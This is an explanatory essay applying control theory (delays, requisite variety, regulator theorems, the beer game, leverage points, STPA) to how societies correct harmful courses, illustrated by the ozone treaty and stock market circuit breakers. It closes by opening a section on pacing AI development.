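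Watt's own governor had a different fault. If the steam pressure rose, the engine settled slightly above its normal speed, because the balls had to stay higher to keep the valve further closed. Maxwell called such devices *moderators*. If each extra turn per minute adds 10 units of resistance, 20 extra units of driving force leave the engine running two turns per minute too fast. Maxwell reserved the word *governor* for devices that keep adding resistance for as long as the engine is too fast. This removes the error but makes overshooting possible.

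Maxwell could not find the full conditions for more complicated machines. In 1877 he helped judge a mathematics prize that went to Edward Routh for solving the problem, according to the lecture slides *Routh–Hurwitz Criterion*. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener drew attention to Maxwell's neglected paper and extended the study of feedback from machines to living things. He took the book's title from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the origin of "governor".

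### What happens when a correction comes late

A short equation shows how delay can turn a remedy into a new problem. Suppose a harm *x* grows by a fraction *g* each period. Each period, an official also subtracts *k* times the newest reading available, which is *d* periods old:

x(t+1) = (1 + g)·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

Here *x* is the distance above a safe level, so a negative value means the correction has gone too far, as when a central bank fighting inflation causes prices to fall. If the harm grows by 10 per cent each period, *g* is 0.1, and the harm dies out only for certain values of *k*.

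| Delay in periods | Values of *k* that make the harm die out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0.1 and 2.1 |
| 1 | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| 2 | Between 0.1 and about 0.59 |

The lower limit on *k* is always 0.1, because a weaker correction removes less harm than growth adds. There is an upper limit because a correction that is too strong overshoots. Without a delay, each period multiplies the harm by 1.1 − *k*, and the harm shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1.

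If each period multiplies the harm by a fixed number *r*, a one-period delay gives r² − 1.1r + k = 0. The product of the two solutions for *r* is *k*, so at least one has a size of 1 or more once *k* reaches 1. For a two-period delay, the equation is r³ − 1.1r² + k = 0, and the upper limit on *k* is where k² + 1.1k = 1.

The next table follows a harm of 100 that appears in period 0, when all earlier readings were zero.

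| Period | No delay, *k* = 0.8 | Two-period delay, *k* = 0.2 | Two-period delay, *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 9 | 121 | 121 |
| 3 | 3 | 113 | 53 |
| 4 | 1 | 102 | −30 |
| 5 | 0 | 88 | −129 |
| 6 | 0 | 75 | −185 |
| 8 | 0 | 50 | −94 |
| 11 | 0 | 25 | 287 |

The strong correction works very well without a delay and fails badly with one. In period 3 of the last column, the harm has fallen to 53, but the official sees the 110 from period 1 and subtracts 88. In the next period the harm is gone, but the official sees 121 and subtracts another 97. The gentle correction works, but slowly, and the harm is still above its starting level in period 4.

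A gentle correction does not always work. If the delay is at least one period, no value of *k* works once *g* reaches 1/*d*, because any correction strong enough to outpace the growth is too strong for the delay. This rule cannot control a harm that grows by 10 per cent a year if the readings are ten years old, or one that doubles every year if they are one year old. Laws on AI could face the same limit if the technology changes much faster than legislatures act.

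A controller with an accurate model can do better, because it can calculate the present state from an old reading and account for its past corrections. With the same two-period delay, the controller receives the period 0 reading of 100 in period 2, calculates that the harm will reach 133.1 in period 3, and subtracts exactly that amount. In period 3 it receives a reading of 110, but it does nothing because its earlier correction has already dealt with that harm. The harm is gone after three periods.

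This depends on the model being right. If the harm actually grew by 20 per cent, it would have reached 172.8, and the same correction would leave about 40. Even a perfect model can't prevent a new, unexpected harm from growing for two periods before anyone sees it.

Another way to reduce delay is to measure the cause of a problem before the problem appears. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a freezing wind. When the cow's blood cools, part of its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air earlier, so the cow can start warming itself before its blood cools. A governor can respond only after the problem appears, since the engine must run too fast before the balls rise.

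### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller may see a problem in time and still have no suitable response. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a rule about this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a helmsman faces four currents and has three possible responses. The table shows the boat's resulting heading.

| The current pushes the boat | He turns 10° right | He does nothing | He turns 10° left |
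|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | On course | 10° left | 20° left |
| Not at all | 10° right | On course | 10° left |
| 10° right | 20° right | 10° right | On course |
| 20° right | 30° right | 20° right | 10° right |

The helmsman can stay on course in the first three currents but not in the fourth. Within each column all four results differ, so using the same response for two currents always produces two different headings. The *law of requisite variety* generalises this to *r* disturbances and *c* responses. A controller facing such a table can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. Here *r*/*c* is four-thirds, so the four currents must produce at least two headings. To keep the same heading in all four, the helmsman needs a fourth response, a turn of 20° left.

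A controller also needs to know which disturbance it faces. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. To tell eight equally likely disturbances apart, a controller needs the answers to three yes-or-no questions. If it gets only one answer, it can sort them into just two groups, however many responses it can make.

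People can also reduce the number of responses they need by making the system less sensitive to disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, includes a term for this buffering. For example, a boat with a deeper keel drifts less, so some currents no longer need a response. The limit also does not apply where one response works against many disturbances, as a ship's lifeboats do.

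Writers on management often apply the law to companies and even whole countries. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such uses more art than science. The criticism is fair, because nobody can list every disturbance a country might face, let alone fill in the table. The law still gives a reason to doubt a regulator whose only response is a fine, but we can't use it to work out how many responses would be enough.

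### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby call a regulator *optimal* if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. This result is narrower than the title of their paper, which suggests that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

Suppose a helmsman sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same current, and the two turns lead to different headings. He is not optimal, because he could make the boat's heading more predictable by shifting towards whichever turn leads to the more common heading. An optimal helmsman might still alternate between two actions that lead to the same heading, but dropping one would make him simpler without changing the result. He then has a list with one action for each current, which is what Conant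 and Ashby mean by a model.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a regulator contains a picture of the world or can predict anything. It also doesn't cover every optimal regulator, because some are more complicated than they need to be, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge. "Optimal" here means that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, even if the outcome is bad, as when a helmsman hits the same rock every time.

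The looser version of the good regulator theorem, that every good regulator must contain a model, remains common. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) repeats it, though the paper rightly rejects using the theorem as proof that machines are conscious. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

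Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. They count an agent as a good regulator if it can keep conditions within chosen limits indefinitely from at least some starting points, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25°C. An observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, but the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. Neither theorem shows that a government needs a detailed model of society. Delay is a better argument for having a model, because an official with old readings has to estimate current conditions.

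### The beer distribution game

People find delays hard to handle even in a simple system. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reported an experiment with the *beer distribution game*, which MIT had developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders more from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. The game works as follows:

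- Each player starts with 12 cases of beer and ships four a week. New beer takes several weeks to arrive after an order, and longer if the supplier has run out.
- Every case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and every case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1.
- Customers want four cases a week at first. In week 5 this rises to eight, where it stays.
- Only the retailer sees what customers want, and the players may not discuss their plans. Each team tries to keep its total cost low.

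Customer demand changed only once, but orders swung wildly. Factory orders peaked around week 20 at an average of 32 cases a week, four times customer demand. Players ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and then accumulated unwanted stock. On average, teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with the best settings and the same limited information.

Sterman's figures come from 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. He had records of about 48 games but discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to be among the worst, so players overall probably did slightly worse than his figures suggest.

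He found that a simple formula accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

Here *a* is the strength of the correction, like *k* in the earlier example, and *b* is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value for *b* was 1, but the players' average was 0.34. Sterman compares these players to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived yet.

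One factory manager ignored the beer already on order and made up 65 per cent of any shortfall each week. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases. Another manager had a more erratic customer but counted everything on order and made up only 35 per cent of the shortfall, which made the whole chain steadier. Players who count everything on order can correct much faster without causing swings, for the same reason that a controller who remembers past corrections can.

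Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman's team asked them afterwards to draw customer demand, most drew a large rise and fall, and some didn't believe the true figures. This makes the fault hard to correct, since players who blame customers will try to forecast demand better instead of changing how they order. Better forecasts don't solve the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, told all the players how likely each level of demand was, and orders still swung more widely further up the chain.

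The game lasts about 90 minutes, and real managers have more time, better records and more practice. Sterman doubts that a real manager would forget what the firm has on order. But in industries such as commercial construction, many companies may respond to the same shortage without knowing what the others have started to build. The harm is emergent because each company can keep perfect accounts while together they build far too much.

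### Meadows's places to intervene

If the way people respond is part of the problem, a bigger correction may be the wrong remedy. The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of remedy in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to an overfished lake.

| Place to intervene | Example for a lake |
|---|---|
| 12. Numbers, such as taxes and limits | Cut the catch limit by 5 per cent |
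| 11. Size of reserves | Leave more fish in the lake in good years |
| 10. Physical structure | Reduce the number of harbours |
| 9. Length of delays | Count the fish monthly instead of yearly |
| 8. Strength of balancing feedback | Close the lake whenever the count is low |
| 7. Strength of reinforcing feedback | Limit how fast profits can buy new boats |
| 6. Flow of information | Publish every boat's catch |
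| 5. Rules | Give each village its own part of the lake |
| 4. Power to change the system's structure | Let fishers create new institutions |
| 3. Goals | Aim for a lasting fishery, not the largest catch |
| 2. Beliefs behind the goals | Stop thinking of fish as free for the taking |
| 1. Ability to question any set of beliefs | Treat even the new beliefs as provisional |

Meadows thought that people spend most of their effort on the numbers, which seldom change how a system behaves. She ranked slowing growth above strengthening the correction, and the earlier equation shows one advantage of slower growth. The simple rule works with a delay of at most nine periods when a harm grows by 10 per cent a period, and at most 19 when it grows by 5 per cent. Meadows also noted that delays often cannot be shortened, and that slowing the change may then be easier.

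To show the value of information, she told a story about nearly identical Dutch houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Households that could see the meter used roughly a third less electricity, although the price was the same.

She based the ranking on her experience rather than a systematic comparison, and presented it as tentative. It also takes little account of how hard each change is to make. Changing what a society believes might have more effect than changing a tax, but a government is more likely to know how to change the tax. Changing a number can also matter a great deal near a threshold. In the equation with a two-period delay, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.7 makes a working correction fail.

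### Leveson's control method

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies control theory to industrial accidents and treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. The controller, which may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator, acts on a *process model*, its estimate of the system's current state. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even though no part has failed.

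In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands:

1. After maintenance, operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside.
2. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid and the pellets reacted and gave off gas.
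3. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. The operators couldn't see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and added heat.
4. When the liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the gas flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

The safety devices had worked as their designers intended. The controls above the operators were also weak. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell plants without causing an explosion, but the people at Moerdijk did not act on them. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures and made only a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

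Leveson's method for finding such faults in advance, called STPA, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for control actions that could be dangerous, such as closing the outlet while gas is still forming. Finally they work out why a person or machine might take such an action.

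The analysis also identifies the assumptions that safety depends on, so that people can monitor them. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have given a warning long before any pressure gauge did. Leveson and Stephanopoulos extend the approach to insurers' standards and legislation, which also constrain a plant.

The best evidence Leveson cites for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. A team using HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, recommended 436 actions but missed a design fault that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the fault with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson invented the method she recommends. She says scientific comparisons in the industry are only beginning.

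### People can see the correction coming

The main objection to applying control theory to society is that people, unlike engines, can foresee a correction and resist it. Landowners who hear that a ban on felling is coming may cut down their trees first. In the earlier equation, if news of the correction raised growth from 10 to 20 per cent during the two-period delay, the harm would reach 144 before anyone acted on it, instead of 121. People can also falsify readings or lobby to weaken the rule. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models based on past behaviour can mislead governments because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart's law is a related warning that measures tend to become unreliable when they are used as targets.

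Foresight can also help a controller. Drivers slow down before they reach a speed camera, so the correction takes effect before the offence. This depends on drivers believing that the camera works and that they will be fined, whereas an engine's governor works regardless of what the owner believes.

Most of Sterman's players did not foresee the results of their own orders. This is evidence that foresight has limits, contrary to economic models that assume people never make systematic mistakes about the economy. But officials may misjudge delays just as badly as the people they are trying to regulate.

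Engineers can also treat resistance as part of the system. Conant and Ashby describe the regulated system as the regulator's opponent, and Leveson uses STPA to look for sabotage as well as accidents. Under Ashby's law, each new way of evading a rule may require a new response, so a regulator with a fixed set of powers will gradually become less effective against inventive opponents. It can keep up only if someone can give it new powers quickly enough.

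Resistance is weaker when people help to make the rules, as the fishers of Alanya did. They chose the standard themselves, and each boat acted as a sensor for the others. An engine's owner can choose a speed, but citizens disagree about what they want. Control theory can't settle that disagreement, because its equations work just as well for a standard that most people reject.

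## When have societies corrected a harmful technological course?

In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement from the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

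Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of these chemicals, began as a safety improvement. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced CFCs, which don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to a meeting of chemists by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam.

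CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and this is also why they reach the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them:

1. The gas survives for decades, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies.
2. Ultraviolet light breaks it apart there and frees atoms of chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which destroys the ozone.
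4. It then gives up that oxygen atom and is free to attack another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on the basis of a forecast, since nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as suspect. Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly and slightly, not to develop a hole over Antarctica.

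### A treaty that governments could tighten

The 1987 treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. That cut was too small because the gases last so long. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas, 1 per cent of which breaks down each year, and factories add 5 units a year. If the factories cut their emissions to 2.5 units, the total still rises by 1.5 units in the first year. They would have to cut emissions by 80 per cent to hold the total at 100, and a complete stop would still leave about 60 units after 50 years.

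Governments had expected to revise the limits. Article 6 of the treaty requires them to review the rules at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. About 230 scientists from 30 countries helped prepare the tenth scientific report, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

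The treaty also lets governments act on these reports quickly. They can use an *adjustment* to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The decision binds every party within months, and no parliament has to ratify it. To cover a new chemical, governments need an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

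Governments adjusted the Montreal Protocol in six different years between 1990 and 2007 and amended it five times between 1990 and 2016, according to NOAA's chronology. In 1990, they agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

The treaty has all three parts of a steering mechanism. Its sensors are ground stations, balloons and satellites, its standard is usually the ozone level of 1980, and its actuator is the set of limits that governments impose on factories. Adjustments shorten the delay between a scientific report and a new limit, but the atmosphere still responds slowly because one common CFC lasts for more than a century. Governments could still steer because they monitored the chemicals as well as the ozone, so they didn't have to wait decades to learn whether the limits were strict enough.

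The size of the ozone hole varies too much from year to year for regulators to judge progress from a single year. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals in the air had been as high as in 2000.

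The long-term trend is good. Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. The next assessment in the series, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due out in full at the end of 2026.

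### How scientists traced the missing CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that someone seemed to be breaking the rules. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, was disappearing from the air only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists and campaigners traced the source in several steps:

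1. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the new source was probably in the north. Other measurements suggested eastern Asia.
2. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached foam makers in China, and 18 companies told it that they used CFC-11.
3. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used models of the wind to work out where this air had come from, and found the source mainly in two provinces of north-eastern China.
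4. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Axios' *UN report* (2023) describes this decline as putting the ozone layer back on course. The correction took about seven years from the start of the rise, and most of that time passed before anyone reported the rise. It succeeded partly because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. NOAA says that scientists found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, but cannot tell whether all of them have stopped because the monitoring network has gaps.

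Those gaps remain. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. The treaty's success may contribute to this loss, since governments have less reason to pay to monitor a problem they believe they have solved.

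Some of the remaining problems come from the Montreal Protocol itself, which exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Emissions have been much larger than that and are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to ten years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

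Many manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), are very powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

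### Why has climate policy been harder?

Governments have negotiated about climate change for almost as long as they have about ozone depletion, with much less success. The table compares the two cases on some conditions that probably helped the ozone treaty.

| Condition | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies, for most of which CFCs were a small part of the business | Companies and states that depend on coal, oil or gas for their income |
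| Substitutes | Good enough for most uses within about ten years | Cheap for electricity, but still expensive for steel and flying |
| Measurement | CFCs have no significant natural source, so new emissions stand out | Plants, soils and oceans also release and absorb carbon dioxide |
| Scientific reports | At least every four years, because the treaty requires it | Governments negotiate each timetable |
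| Stricter limits | One decision can bind every party | Each country sets its own target |
| Trade | Parties may not trade the chemicals with outsiders | The Paris Agreement has no such rule |
| Help for poorer countries | $695 million for 2027–2029 | More than $100 billion a year since 2022 |

The trade rule reduced what a country could gain by staying out of the treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does best when others give up CFCs and it keeps selling them. Once most of the large markets had joined, a country outside the treaty had few customers and few suppliers. The fund gave poorer countries a reason to join by paying for their switch away from CFCs. About half of the fund's latest $695 million is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

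NOAA describes the Montreal Protocol as stimulating the development of CFC substitutes, so governments set limits first and industry then found ways to meet them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted regulation for years but accepted the need for international limits in 1986. Such limits were easier to accept because they would also bind its competitors, and with its strong research department, DuPont could hope to sell the replacements.

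The difference in scientific reports affects the delay. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Countries that dislike the reports' possible findings can slow the timetable. This is harder under the ozone treaty because its deadline is in the text.

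Climate policy hasn't failed completely. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the November 2026 UN climate summit, puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their national plans. Some projections from before the 2015 Paris Agreement had exceeded 4°C. The negotiators who drafted it have an interest in showing progress, and cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered the figure even without a treaty. But the course seems to have changed, even though several of the conditions in the table were missing.

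Two cases are too few to tell which of the seven differences mattered most. The number of companies probably mattered less than how much they stood to lose. A few companies also extract most of the world's fossil fuel, but they can't use the same facilities to make a replacement.

### Stopping the stock market

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20 per cent. Regulators responded the next year with market-wide *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. In Vereckey's article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen says the idea was to let everyone take a deep breath and gather information.

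The first halt, on 27 October 1997, exposed a fault in the rule. The limits were fixed numbers of points, so they became stricter as the index rose. A fall of 350 points is 10 per cent of an index at 3,500, but by 1997 it was only about 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell rapidly, and within 24 minutes they reached the next limit, which closed the market for the day. Regulators then replaced the points with percentages and set wider limits.

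The Flash Crash of May 2010 exposed the opposite fault: some shares lost nearly all their value for a few minutes, but the market as a whole did not fall by the 10 per cent then needed to reach the first limit. Regulators added pauses for individual shares. At first, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators also tightened the limits for the whole market from 2013.

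| Rule | First limit | Next limit | When prices reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in 1997 | 350 points: 30-minute halt | 550 points: market closes | Both on 27 October 1997 |
| United States since 2013 | 7%: 15-minute halt | 13%: another 15 minutes; 20%: market closes | The first on four days in March 2020 |
| China in January 2016 | 5%: 15-minute halt | 7%: market closes | Both on 4 January and again on 7 January |

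In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the American market fell far enough to trigger the 7 per cent trading halt four times in ten days, but never reached the 13 per cent limit. The halts may have prevented a larger fall. However, Chen found no obvious sign that the market had stopped working properly as it approached the limits, and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. Either could be true, because we can't observe the same month without the rule.

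China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. After violent price swings in 2015, its regulator introduced them at the start of 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, shares fell 5 per cent and trading paused. When it resumed, prices took seven minutes to reach the 7 per cent limit, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened, and the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

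The Chinese limits were also close together. After the first halt, prices could fall only two more percentage points before the market closed for the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell at once. The American limits leave six points between the first halt and the second.

### Can a safety limit attract the danger?

Traders have long suspected that prices move faster as they approach a trading halt, a pattern they call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017; later version with Hao Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how much a share will eventually pay, and the more optimistic group borrows money to buy extra shares.

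Suppose optimists think a share is worth 100, pessimists think it is worth 80, and optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth. In the model, the price without a circuit breaker is the average of the two values, weighted by wealth, which is 98. A halt changes this in four steps:

1. Bad news brings the price closer to the limit.
2. Optimists realise that they may soon be unable to sell. An investor who holds shares with borrowed money could be ruined if more bad news arrived while the market was closed, so they start selling in advance.
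3. The pessimists have to buy these shares, but they will do so only at a lower price.
4. The lower price brings the limit closer still, and more optimists sell.

By the time the market closes, no optimist is willing to hold shares with borrowed money, so the price has to match the pessimists' value of 80. The rule was meant to provide balancing feedback but has added reinforcing feedback. The effect is larger when there are few pessimists, which surprised Chen and colleagues. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would start at 90, and the approach of the halt could lower it by only 10 points instead of 18.

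The main argument for circuit breakers is that a pause can reduce panic and confusion. The model assumes a perfectly working market with neither, so it can show a halt's drawbacks but not all its benefits. Even in this market, a halt makes extremely large price swings within a day less likely, though it makes medium-sized swings more likely.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report evidence that supports the model. They measured how far the price of the E-mini, the contract at the centre of the Flash Crash, was from the nearest limit at each moment from 2013 to 2020. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. One strength of the method is that it uses many days when the market came closer to a limit without reaching it, rather than only a handful of actual halts. But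 markets tend to be turbulent after large falls whether or not a halt is near, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the rule caused the turbulence.

Two studies of particular episodes give further support. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the two halts of January 2016 failed to calm the market and made prices slower to reflect the news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines shares with their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times stronger once the whole market was within 3 per cent of a halt. The sample was small, and other measures may give a weaker result.

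The best evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. In most of them, trading fell and the market became steadier shortly before the limit, whereas the model predicts more trading and larger swings. One possible reason is that three of the four American halts came within minutes of the opening. Prices had already fallen overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell. The effect may therefore depend on how quickly a market approaches its limit, as well as on how close together the limits are.

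*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that pausing trading in one share helps keep trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling, though it may not improve later trading in the paused share. Perrow's theory would predict this benefit, because the pause loosens a tight coupling.

Regulators could also base trading halts on a better signal than the size of a price fall. A large fall may mean that the market is panicking, or only that investors are responding sensibly to terrible news. Chen wants regulators to look for more direct signs of disorder. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt triggered by how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen, and finds that this weakens the magnet effect in a model.

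Chen and colleagues also warn regulators against basing a limit on past market falls. Suppose that before a country had circuit breakers, its market fell by 5 per cent on one day each year. A regulator might expect a 5 per cent limit to stop trading once a year, but the limit would change how people trade, so halts would be more frequent. This kind of miscalculation may have contributed to China's mistake, though Chinese shares were also volatile enough to make 5 per cent a tight limit even without a magnet effect.

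### What if there is only one attempt?

The first version of each remedy was faulty. The 1987 limits on CFCs were too weak to stop the chemicals from accumulating, the American market rule used the wrong units, and the Chinese rule seems to have made matters worse. In each case people could see what had gone wrong and change the rule. Chen says regulators designed circuit breakers largely by "intuition and trial and error".

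Trial and error works well when a society can recover from each error. If each attempt at a remedy has an even chance of working, three attempts give a seven in eight chance of at least one success. If the first failure is irreversible, the chance stays at one half. China's regulator could abandon its rule after four days because a bad week on the stock market is a recoverable loss.

The ozone treaty comes closer to what an irreversible danger would require, because governments acted before the evidence was complete. When they signed it in September 1987, scientists were still flying research aircraft through the ozone hole to find out whether chlorine had caused it. The 1974 forecast had already persuaded several governments to restrict spray cans when ozone loss had been predicted but not observed. A sound theory, a low cost of acting and a small number of large producers were enough to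 bring about some action without a disaster happening first.

But that forecast missed the most serious damage, the ozone hole, which people learned about only after it had formed. The outcome also depended on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have chosen compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought the result could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. The same treaty, with the same assessments and adjustments, would then have come too late.

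### Are the successes typical?

People who write about solving global problems often use the ozone layer as an example because the effort to protect it went well. Suppose societies recognised 100 harmful technologies and corrected 20 of them in time. If books described 15 of the successes and only 5 of the failures, a reader would conclude that correction works three times in four, when the true figure is one in five.

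Studying only successes also makes it hard to learn why they succeeded. Leaded petrol is a useful comparison because Midgley introduced it too, in the 1920s. A few companies made the additive, other ways to improve petrol existed, and doctors warned about lead poisoning from the start, yet leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. Having few producers and possible substitutes was therefore not enough to end its use quickly. The harm was spread thinly across millions of people, many of them children who lost a little intelligence, and no single measurement alarmed the public as the ozone hole did. The lead industry also paid for much of the early research on whether its product was safe.

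The stock market cases are less affected by this bias, because they include a clear failure in China and the studies of March 2020 cover nine halts instead of the most famous one. But in every case someone had built a correction, so they leave out markets that collapsed without one and dangers that nobody tried to control.

Even a complete list of past cases would be misleading about the largest dangers. It could include near misses and recoveries, but not a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Any surviving society would find no such catastrophe in its history, whether it had been careful or lucky.

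## How could AI development be steered?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down in case they are needed. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

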